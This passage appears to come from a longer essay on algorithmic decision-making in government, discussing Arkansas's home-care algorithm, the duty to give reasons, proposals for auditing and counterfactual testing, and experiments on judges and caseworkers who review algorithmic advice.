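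Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, object more broadly that legislatures give agencies wide powers largely because agencies have expertise, and that an agency weakens the case for those powers when it cannot understand its own software. Coglianese and Lehr could answer that expertise in testing a system is enough, but this would defend only an agency that has tested its system on the people it deals with. Wisconsin had not done so when it sentenced Loomis.

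A legislature can deal with much of the problem directly. The Austrian ban applied only if there was no suitable legal basis by January 2021. Parliament could have passed a law that named the outcome AMAS was to predict, the data it could use and the support each group would receive. Jobseekers would then have known who had made those choices, and members of parliament would have had to defend them.

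## Arkansas home care and the duty to give reasons

When Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how much home care disabled people received, nobody on the state's side could explain its results, even in court. In Austria, by contrast, an adviser who doubted a jobseeker's classification could have read an explanation of it.

### Cuts that officials could not explain

Arkansas used to send a nurse to the homes of disabled people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, to assess how much care they needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services, hoping to save money, hired a software company to build an algorithm that would do this instead. The new system reduced one amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". Calo and Citron describe severely disabled people who spent hours alone without food, medicine or access to a toilet after the change.

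Calo and Citron write that the change hurt nearly half of Arkansas's Medicaid recipients. That looks too broad, since most people on Medicaid do not receive home care. The figure may refer only to those who do.

Residents sued. Officials admitted that they did not know how the algorithm worked, and the people who wrote and sold it could not or would not explain it. Under cross-examination, the department and its partners conceded that they had missed errors the residents' side had found, often because they lacked the expertise to find them. A court barred the department from using the system, but officials in New York were still using the same algorithm when Calo and Citron wrote. If the algorithm was only a tool, the department had to justify the cuts, and its officials did not know enough to do so.

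The error about the amputee was easy to recognise once someone had found the reason for the cut. Whoever wrote the question was presumably thinking of a person who had trouble walking on an infected or injured foot, and did not consider a person with no foot. A nurse visiting the man at home would be unlikely to have made this mistake. The man could have corrected it at once if the department had told him why it had cut his hours.

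Idaho's health and welfare agency also commissioned software to set hours of home care for disabled Medicaid recipients. The software drastically cut people's hours without a meaningful explanation, and recipients challenged it in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). A recipient who does not know why her hours fell cannot tell whether to dispute the assessment of her health, the arithmetic or the budget.

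Simple software can fail in the same way. An older benefits system in Colorado applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public comment. It ended Medicaid for breast cancer patients because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. According to Calo and Citron, programmers usually put wrong rules into benefits systems by mistake or inattention, and the systems often kept no record that would let anyone reconstruct a decision.

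### Whether accuracy would have been enough

An allocation of care can be called accurate only if there is a right answer to compare it with. An algorithm might correctly predict how many hours a nurse would have awarded, or how many hours similar people used in the past. Neither figure is the number of hours a person ought to get, which depends partly on how much help the state should pay for. If past budgets were too small, even a perfect prediction of either figure would give people too few hours.

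But imagine that Arkansas had bought a much better system, which gave people suitable care more often than nurses did, although nobody could explain its results. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that the people affected would still lose something. They give three grounds for the duty to give reasons:

- Reasons let outsiders review a decision and detect bias, and they encourage the public to cooperate.
- An official has to show that her decision follows from the law.
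- People can understand reasons, and officials who withhold them fail to respect that ability. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw wrote that a person under such authority becomes "a mere object of the law or political power".

The third ground does not depend on results. A claimant is owed reasons even if they would not help her win.

English law imposes no general duty on officials to give reasons, but an appeal judge said in 2017 that they should usually do so unless they have a proper justification for not doing so. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, the Court of Appeal said that judges have a duty to give reasons so that the losing side knows why it lost, and because having to give reasons makes a decision more likely to rest on the evidence. The second purpose applies directly to Arkansas, where an official who had to write to an amputee that he was losing care because he had no foot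 problems might have telephoned to check first.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi conclude that acting on an inscrutable prediction has a moral drawback. They accept that faster and more accurate decisions may often outweigh it, but they do not say how to weigh it. Their examples range from bail hearings to choosing which factories to inspect. An inspector who visits a factory because of an unexplained prediction still has to find a violation, and the owner can then respond to what she found. Someone whose care falls from 40 hours a week to 30 gets no such second stage. The drawback is therefore much more serious when the output ends an inquiry than when it starts one.

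Their argument concerns only inscrutable algorithms. The real Arkansas system may not have been one, because the residents' side traced the cut in the amputee's care to a single answer. There was a reason for the cut, but the department had not taken the trouble to find it.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry about the cumulative effect of such decisions. They use the sociologist Max Weber's idea of disenchantment, the conviction that we could find out how the conditions of our lives work if we wished to. Few people understand the tax code, for example, but they can ask an accountant to explain it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi don't predict this, but they warn that if predictions nobody can explain come to govern benefits, visas and bail, people may again see government as mysterious, even if it is more accurate than before.

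### Explaining the design instead of the decision

One reply is that an agency can explain an algorithm's design, including its training data, method and tests, even if it cannot explain a particular output. Sarid and Ben-Zvi respond with the example of an official who denies a claim for benefits and refuses to say why. Instead, she tells the claimant who appointed her, under what law, and what she does to avoid bias. Her account may be true and thorough, but it does not tell the claimant why the claim was denied.

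The example is persuasive, although it includes unusually little design information because Sarid and Ben-Zvi define the term to exclude the criteria officials use to decide. Suppose instead that an agency follows the proposal by Loi and colleagues and discloses that its software awards hours of care to prevent falls and seriously misjudges one person in ten. A claimant can object to that goal or error rate, but she still cannot tell whether the software misjudged her. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes transparency from accountability, which requires that people be able to question the logic behind a decision. The rebuttal therefore holds for decisions about a particular person, although explaining the design can help justify using the system.

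Sarid and Ben-Zvi soften their position if a statute expressly tells officials to use an algorithm. An official can then explain how each decision follows from the law, because the law told her to follow the output. This is a good argument for getting a legislature's approval, but that approval satisfies only the second of their three grounds. Even if a legislature authorised officials to decide cases by tossing a coin, the loser would learn nothing about her own case.

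### What caused a decision and what justifies it

Another reply is that human minds are opaque too, since nobody can observe how a nurse's brain arrived at 40 hours. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept this but say it doesn't matter, because brain activity causes a decision without justifying it. The law requires an official to give her motivating reason, which is what she believed counted in favour of the decision when she made it. Such a reason can be mistaken. For example, a woman who cannot digest milk may refuse a cake because she wrongly believes it contains milk. That belief is still her reason, and someone who knows the recipe can correct it.

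They cite *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The court wanted the government's genuine justification, which judges and the public could examine. An account of the responsible official's brain chemistry would not have provided that justification.

The distinction is sound, and it refutes the simple form of the reply. If a nurse tells a man that she awarded him 40 hours because he cannot get out of bed alone, he can check whether that is true. He can also ask whether other people in his condition got the same number of hours, and a scan of her brain would not let him do either.

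A harder objection to answer is that people often do not know what moved them and make up their reasons afterwards. Sarid and Ben-Zvi concede that people sometimes give false reasons, knowingly or not. They respond that occasional errors do not make human reasoning inscrutable, and that American courts can look behind an agency's official record if there is strong evidence of bad faith. But how often people's stated reasons match their real ones is an empirical question. Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer it mainly by saying that we tend to believe people know their own reasons, which is weak evidence that people do.

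One defence does not need this assumption. Once a nurse has given a reason, she has to apply it to the next patient or explain the difference, whether or not it was her real reason. But this defence would also let a caseworker follow an unexplained score and then write respectable reasons for the result, or have a chatbot write them. Sarid and Ben-Zvi can rule that out only by requiring officials to state the reasons they actually acted on, so their case against the algorithm depends on people being able to report their own reasons fairly well.

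### Following a source because it is usually right

An official could also give the claimant a second-order reason for following the algorithm, such as that it had been right in 95 of 100 test cases. Hardwig's layperson has the same kind of reason for believing an expert. It includes no facts about the claimant, whereas a first-order reason for the decision would be that she can dress and cook for herself.

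In *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule defend agencies that sometimes act on second-order reasons, such as the need to decide quickly when the facts do not settle a question. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that in such a case the agency has no first-order reasons left to disclose, whereas an algorithm's prediction is supposed to rest on first-order reasons, which the agency acts on but cannot state. They also reject a comparison with tacit knowledge, the things experienced officials know but cannot easily put into words. They argue that this knowledge comes from particular times and places, while a prediction comes from statistics.

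This rebuttal fits badly with the previous one. The numbers inside a trained model cause its output much as neurons cause a nurse's decision. If neurons cannot be reasons, neither can these numbers, so the agency withholds no reasons by not disclosing them. Sarid and Ben-Zvi could answer that the reasons are facts about the claimant that affected the prediction, such as two falls last winter. That answer works for a few familiar facts, but less well for a thousand weak correlations like the one between breakfast fruit and shoes. A claimant who learned that buying oranges had lowered her care hours would know part of the cause, but her buying oranges could not justify the cut.

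Officials can also properly rely on second-order reasons. A court accepts an Alcotest reading because the machine is reliable, but it can still tell the driver that he was convicted for having more alcohol in his blood than the law allows. The machine only establishes the amount of alcohol, and a statute explains why that amount matters. In Arkansas, the algorithm's output was the number of hours itself, which left the official no further step to explain. A good record can justify believing a fact, but the agency still owes the claimant an explanation of how the facts led to the decision. An agency could therefore more easily defend an unexplained estimate of someone's risk of falling than an unexplained number of hours, if a public rule set how much care each level of risk required.

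Finally, Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer that good second-order reasons would only show that the loss is worth accepting. They are right, but the loss may be small compared with the benefit. If nurses left six people in 100 with too little care and an unexplained system left only two, the four people it spared would hardly prefer a nurse's decision that came with an explanation. The remaining two would find it harder to prove that the system had failed them, though.

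### Inscrutability as a choice

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable. Somebody designed each system for a purpose, and somebody decided it was good enough to use. Outsiders can ask both of them what the agency wanted, which alternatives it rejected and why, and how it knows that the system does what it was meant to do. If an agency or company uses inadequate technology, Kroll would call that malpractice rather than an unavoidable result of complexity. He points out that doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, but they still face penalties for falling below a standard of care.

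Kroll expects little from explanations of single outputs, because a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation and people tend to believe machines. An individual explanation also cannot reveal that a system treats one group worse than another. He puts more weight on design records, testing, and audits that compare a system's inputs with its outputs.

He also recommends starting, as aircraft designers do, with invariants, which are properties that must always hold. If moving a control must always move part of the wing, the designers might fit a second motor in case the first one fails. Arkansas could have required that a worsening disability never reduce anyone's hours of care. A tester could then have entered two otherwise identical people, one with an injured foot and one who had lost that foot. This would probably have exposed the fault before anyone lost care.

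For the amputee, that would have been better than a good explanation after the cut. But it works only if someone thinks of the right property to test beforehand. A claimant who receives reasons can point out a problem the testers didn't think of, because she knows her own circumstances.

Kroll's argument is strongest against officials who claim that nobody could have understood their software. It is a weaker answer to a claimant, who could learn why a department chose a system without learning why it cut her hours. The department may also have had poor grounds for its choice. Kroll accepts that mathematical limits make some programs difficult or impossible to examine, but he thinks designers can work around those limits.

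### Conforming without understanding

Ferreira gives a more direct defence of acting on guidance that nobody can explain. He distinguishes knowing conformity, in which a person understands what justifies the guidance she follows, from mere conformity, in which she only knows how to follow it. His main example is a bank manager who must assess small businesses with too little financial history for an ordinary credit score. An algorithm compares them with past borrowers on more details than a person could weigh by hand, perhaps including customer reviews. If it sorts the applicants well enough, sound businesses get loans and the bank gets its money back.

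On this view, the manager never understood such applicants, so he gives up no understanding in exchange for better results. If he refused to act until he understood them, he would have no good way to decide, and some sound businesses would go without loans. Ferreira adds that a practice survives more easily if people can take part before they fully understand it, as children and trainees do.

Ferreira admits that conformity alone is second-best. A manager who does not know how the factors combine cannot apply the guidance to a new kind of case. A manager who wrongly believes that customer reviews decide everything is even worse off, because he will draw confident conclusions from them. Ferreira also mentions skin cancer software that learned to associate cancer with rulers, because doctors more often place a ruler beside lesions that turn out to be cancerous. Such software could do well for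 years and then fail in a clinic that never used rulers.

Ferreira assumes that the guidance works so he can ask whether a lack of understanding is a problem in itself. Officials in Arkansas could not assume this. His example of the child and the stove also differs from government, because a child who obeys her parents avoids a burn herself, whereas the Arkansas officials followed the algorithm and other people went without care.

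He allows one exception that may cover decisions like these. Conformity alone is not enough if understanding is part of a practice's purpose, as it is in education and, some philosophers argue, in legal judgments. If a benefits decision is meant to let the claimant see and dispute its grounds, an unexplained output cannot achieve that purpose, however accurate it is. Ferreira's disagreement with Sarid and Ben-Zvi about algorithms is therefore smaller than it seems. Both sides could accept an unexplained prediction that sends an inspector to a factory. They would differ on whether giving reasons is part of the purpose of an ordinary administrative decision.

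### Inspecting a program more closely than an expert

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, questions how much people learn from the reasons human experts give. American regulators took three years, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation to change one number in the air quality standard for fine particles. In a technical Supreme Court case about emissions in the 1980s, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted that when he got confused, "I go with the agency." Caputo argues that courts have largely stopped checking whether an agency is right and instead check whether it followed the proper procedure and gave plausible reasons. An agency may therefore satisfy the duty to give reasons while informing almost no one.

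He suggests that research on AI may eventually let overseers verify an agency's reasoning in ways "impossible with human administrators", though he calls this possibility speculative. A program is already easier to test than a nurse in one respect. A tester can run it on the same man a thousand times, changing one answer each time, whereas a nurse cannot forget a patient and assess him again as if he had both feet. Such tests show how the program behaves, but they do not show that the behaviour is justified.

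Caputo's more immediate proposals are closer to Kroll's. Each system would have a dossier recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An agency would have to go through a new public procedure if an update in effect amended the rule it was applying. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, and one audit could serve for many decisions. This is attractive because federal agencies use AI so widely. They reported 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

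A court might defer too much to an audit. An audit might correctly find that a home-care system works well on average and still miss a fault that affects a few amputees. A court should therefore defer only on the kinds of cases the auditors tested. Arkansas would also have needed someone able to carry out or read the audit, and its officials had admitted gaps in their expertise.

### Running the case again with different answers

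Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes that anyone who loses a job, loan or benefit partly because of an algorithm should have a right to test it. The claimant could ask for access within 30 days, submit up to 50 altered versions of her case, and see the score and ranking each one produced, but she would not see inside the model. The organisation would have to use the version that made the decision, and if it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour her. European law entitles some people to learn how different data would have changed a result, but under Stewart's proposal the claimant would choose which data to change.

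The right would apply even if the organisation said the score had only advised a human. If the score influenced the human, Stewart argues, the organisation should explain why the score is so sensitive to a small change. If it did not, the organisation should explain why it uses the software at all. This is a good answer to the argument that the score is a mere tool, because the claimant does not have to prove what the official was thinking.

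Stewart illustrates the idea with Maria, an invented engineer aged 58. An employer's software gives her application 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She tests four changes:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 |

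Three of the changes take her past the pass mark, which gives her grounds for an appeal, as would a shift of more than 15 percentile points in her ranking. The employer would then have to explain why the differences were legitimate, and it could lose if it said only that the software had learned them from old data.

The tests are not equally convincing. Changing the graduation year gives good evidence that the software responds to age, although the altered application still claims 25 years of experience for someone who graduated in 2011. The new name changes Maria's apparent sex and ethnicity together, so she would need further tests to separate them. The last test replaces some programming skills with newer ones, which an employer may have good reason to prefer. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which versions are equivalent and leaves this to whoever decides the appeal.

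A claimant who runs enough tests will also find one that shifts the ranking substantially. Stewart estimates that about 8 percent of altered inputs would shift a ranking by 20 points or more. At that rate, 50 independent tests would have about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.92⁵⁰) of producing at least one such shift. Whoever hears the appeal should therefore see every test the claimant ran, including those that changed nothing.

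Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes about algorithms. Among those that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. All four cases in which people had received a detailed explanation but no such evidence failed. He acknowledges that people with stronger cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. Other reasons for caution are that he classified the cases alone and that the totals differ between his tables. In borderline cases he counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, and such people probably had better cases anyway. He also describes *Wakefield* in his reference list as having required disclosure of DNA software, but the court had admitted the results without that disclosure.

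The case for the right does not depend on those figures. In an invented version of the Arkansas case, a man who has lost a foot could learn what he needs from three runs:

| | Foot amputated? | Foot problems? | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| His true answers | Yes | No | 24 |
| Before the operation | No | Yes | 32 |
| With a healthy foot | No | No | 24 |

The software adds eight hours of care for a diseased foot and none for a missing one. The amputee can show this without seeing the formula. Stewart's grounds for appeal mainly cover changes that affect the result when they should not, so they would have to be extended to changes, such as losing a foot, that should affect the result but do not.

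Fifty runs are enough to check a suspicion but not to test the whole system. If a form has 20 yes-or-no questions, a claimant needs 21 runs to try her true answers and then change each one separately. That leaves 29 runs for 190 possible pairs of changes, so she could easily miss a fault that appears only when two particular answers change together. She also cannot test the effect of anything that is not on the form.

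Many people who receive home care could not do this testing alone. Stewart proposes standard tests that run on request, reports in plain language and publicly funded testers. He compares these testers with the trained testers who have long sent matched applicants to landlords to detect housing discrimination. Organisations might program their systems to behave better during a test, as some carmakers did with emissions, so regulators would need to make unannounced checks. He would let a licensed representative test fraud detection systems so that fraudsters could not learn how to avoid detection.

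Such a test can show what caused a result. Loi and colleagues point out that explanations based on altered inputs presuppose that the model's grounds for a decision are appropriate. The amputee's three runs would show that the software gave him nothing for his missing foot, but not how much care he should get. An official would still have to decide that and give him a reason he could dispute.

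## Experiments on officials who review algorithmic advice

The Austrian court accepted the jobseeker algorithm because advisers could override it, and the court saw no sign that they would simply follow the algorithm's output. The claim that an algorithm is a mere tool depends on similar assumptions about its user. A human reviewer protects people from an algorithm's mistakes only if she notices wrong outputs and mostly leaves correct ones alone. Researchers have measured how judges, caseworkers and civil servants respond to algorithmic advice, in some studies by randomly choosing who sees it.

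### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose that an algorithm gets a share e of its outputs wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong outputs and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct ones. The error rate after her review is:

e × (1 − c) + f × (1 − e)

This is lower than e only if c × e is greater than f × (1 − e), meaning she corrects more outputs than she spoils. If e is 5 percent and f is 3 percent, 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and she spoils 285 of the other 9,500. She has to correct more than 285 of the 500 errors, or 57 percent, for her review to lower the error rate.

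| Algorithm's error rate | Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Correct outputs she spoils (f = 3%) | Share of errors she must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 297 | impossible |
| 5% | 500 | 285 | more than 57% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 270 | more than 27% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 240 | more than 12% |

The more accurate an algorithm is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If the algorithm is wrong in 1 percent of cases, this reviewer makes the results worse even if she catches every mistake, because she overturns more correct outputs than there are mistakes to catch. A reviewer who overturns outputs at random reverses correct and incorrect ones at the same rate, so she helps only if the algorithm is wrong more than half the time.

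The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If each of the algorithm's mistakes does five times as much harm as one of the reviewer's, she needs to catch only about 11 percent of the algorithm's mistakes in the 5 percent case. The formula also assumes a yes-or-no output, where rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. A nurse who sees that 24 hours of care is too little may still choose the wrong number of hours.

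Authorities rarely know c or f. They can more easily count how often officials depart from the algorithm, but that count includes both corrections and new mistakes.

### Dutch experiments on automation bias

Automation bias would lower c, because a reviewer who follows the machine despite contrary evidence will miss its errors. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for this bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first group did not follow the prediction more than the second. A second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result.

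The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. A reviewer with this tendency would catch fewer of the errors that harm the minority, so her review could introduce discrimination even if the algorithm made mistakes equally often for every group.

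The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory risk algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If they are right, this alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

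In these experiments, people did not defer to a machine more than to an expert. The experiments are weaker evidence that people resist bad advice, because participants could have deferred too much to both. Participants also had the contrary evidence in front of them, while a busy caseworker may have to look for it, and failing to look can be a form of automation bias.

### A randomised trial with a Wisconsin judge

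An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how algorithmic advice affects real decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release a person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and nine facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see this advice.

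Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests:

| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Advice was cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Advice was a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
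| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge followed the advice in three-quarters of the cases where it was shown, but made the recommended decision in 70 percent of cases without seeing it. The first figure alone would therefore have overstated the advice's influence. Even without the software, Spanish officers might likewise have chosen many of the VioGén ratings they left unchanged. The Wisconsin judge also imposed cash bail about equally often with and without the advice, so the advice changed which defendants had to pay but had little effect on how many did.

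The researchers could not directly measure whether the decisions improved, because nobody sees how people held on bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation partly solves this problem, because the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. In an invented example with 1,000 people in each group, the judge releases 700 without the advice, and 120 of them cause trouble. With the advice he releases 720, and 122 cause trouble. He correctly releases 598 people instead of 580, so he wrongly holds 18 fewer, and he wrongly releases two more. Overall he makes 16 fewer mistakes, although nobody knows what the people he held would have done.

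In the real data, the advice made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the judge did not reliably identify which recommendations to override. Yet the PSA's recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, because they would have imposed cash bail on many more people who would have behaved well.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, also found little overall effect. But there were signs that the advice made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men whom the PSA rated as risky. If that pattern is real, the judge's use of the PSA widened the difference in how men and women were treated even though the tool ignores gender, and an audit of the PSA alone could not have found this.

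The trial covers one county and its published results are interim, but they are consistent with the wider research. In *Man and Machine*, a review of studies on criminal justice, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Such small effects limit both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from right advice.

### Judges who overrule a bail score

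Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied many more decisions, but without a randomised trial. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 54 percent of recommendations to detain and 12 percent of recommendations to release, or 18 percent overall.

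A judge may overrule the algorithm because she is willing to accept more risk, or because she thinks the defendant's score is wrong. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers used the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how they would have behaved, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York City.

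On average, the judges did worse than the algorithm. Among people released, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the court had released the same number of people by score. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the remaining 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to overrule.

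The judges might have had other aims, such as preventing violence even if more people missed court. But the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers looked at missed court dates, new arrests and violent crime separately.

This seems to contradict the Wisconsin trial, where the algorithm's recommendations were worse than the judge's decisions, but the two studies made different comparisons. The Wisconsin formula recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. Only 5 percent of people went on to be involved in a new violent crime. A formula that strict will often recommend bail when it isn't needed, even if it ranks people well by risk. Holding the release rate fixed removes this difference in strictness and tests only the ranking. An algorithm can therefore rank people by risk better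 than a judge and still give worse advice if someone sets the threshold for "high risk" too low.

### What a recommendation changes besides information

A recommendation can influence an official even if it gives her no new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) examined a change to bail in Kentucky. Judges there already had access to a prediction that rated each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011 they also received a recommendation not to demand money bail from anyone with low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

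Albright compared defendants who received a lenient recommendation after the reform with high-risk defendants, who did not. Lenient decisions for the first group rose by about 50 percent. The reform also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring, and this might explain part of the rise. To measure that effect, she looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the rating changed but the recommendation did not. The jump in judges' decisions at this line suggested that they had already been using the rating in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she estimated that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

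She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points, even though a judge hardly needs software to see that such people are low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. People will blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but if an official recommendation supported the release, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. This complicates the claim that the algorithm is merely a tool, because the user may follow its advice precisely to make herself less accountable.

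Judges' behaviour around elections provides some support for this explanation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. The judges presumably knew no more about defendants before an election than at other times, but they had more reason to fear blame.

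Wrong advice can have the same effect. Albright cites research by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of sentences based on the offence and the offender's record. Officials sometimes miscalculated the range, and sentences moved towards the mistaken recommendation. The guidelines are much simpler than a modern algorithm, and a judge could have checked the calculation.

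A recommendation may change many decisions even if judges reject it most of the time. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median Kentucky judge released 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so overruled the default in the other 63 percent of cases. If the release rate before the reform had been 25 percent, to use an invented figure, the recommendation would have changed 12 decisions in every 100. These figures don't show whether the judges' decisions were right.

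### Swedish caseworkers and American admissions officers

Bail judges have a single official aim, but a caseworker who assigns training to unemployed people may want to help those who need it most or those who would gain most from it, and these can be different people. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer 2025) studies this problem in Sweden, where the public employment service uses an algorithm much like the one Austria planned. It predicts how likely a jobseeker is to find work and recommends support for those with poor prospects. A caseworker then talks to the jobseeker remotely and decides. Jobseekers choose a time slot but not a caseworker, so they are matched with caseworkers almost at random.

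If the service wants to help those most in need, it should leave people to search alone if they would have found work anyway. Rambjer therefore compared the employment rate of people caseworkers left to search alone with the estimated rate for those the algorithm would have chosen. The rate was 1.3 percentage points lower for the caseworkers' choices, and only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Departures from the advice also reduced employment overall.

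Poor judgement does not fully explain this. Caseworkers had to record a reason when they departed from certain recommendations, and when their reason was that the jobseeker had good prospects, they chose better than chance. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were also pursuing aims other than the algorithm's. For example, the algorithm recommended support for immigrants more often than their prospects of finding work justified, and caseworkers partly corrected this by giving more places to native Swedes. This made the treatment of the two groups more equal, but employment then fell among natives and did not change among immigrants.

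In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) asked whether decisions depend on which of two equally good models an institution happens to use. They ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two models, trained on slightly different past data, rated each applicant's chance of admission from one to ten. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about one and a half points. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

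Among applicants whose scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that the scores swayed officers. The results rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but even an effect of that size would matter to applicants. Only about 4 percent of them were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter through luck alone.

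The result also does not show that the officers corrected anything. They may have discounted small differences between scores, or paid little attention to the scores. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, used no cut-off, and gave officers essays and recommendation letters that were more informative about the applicant. An asylum caseworker reading a dialect report often has much less other evidence to weigh against the algorithm's output.

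### What the reviewer knows and the algorithm does not

Defenders of human review reply that officials often have information the algorithm lacks. The 10 percent of bail judges who outperformed the algorithm are evidence for this. Angelova and colleagues built a program that imitated these judges' decisions using only the facts available to the original algorithm. If the judges had merely made better use of those facts, the program would have done as well as they did. The judges did better, so they must have been using other information. The less successful judges did worse than the program that imitated them, which suggests that the extra information misled them.

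The researchers found some of the reasons why some judges did worse than others. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little weight to warnings from court staff. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the better judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

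The estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which individual judges were better, so a court would struggle to let only those judges overrule the score. An authority with fewer cases would find it even harder. Sweden's practice of recording reasons may be more useful, because an authority can pool the overrides that cite the same reason and see whether they turned out well.

The bail judges had little chance to learn about defendants. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Their poor results are therefore weaker evidence about officials who interview a person at length or visit her home.

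The evidence for human review is better in child protection. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova in which the software had shown call screeners some incorrect risk scores. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Because the researchers knew which scores were wrong, the study comes close to directly measuring whether reviewers catch errors. In another study that Lee and colleagues cite, screeners in Allegheny County reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation to 9 percent, from the 20 percent that would have resulted if they had followed the algorithm.

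Discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky, where an earlier paper by Albright, also cited by Lee and colleagues, found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The right to override does not by itself make decisions fairer or less fair. The screeners could consult a family's records and hear the caller's account, both of which might contradict a wrong score. A reviewer who has only the information the software used has little basis for noticing its mistakes.

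### Green's critique and Article 14

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight. He argues that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make it seem acceptable to use algorithms that governments should not be using at all. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person also takes the blame when something goes wrong, although the agency chose the software and decided how much time she had for each case.

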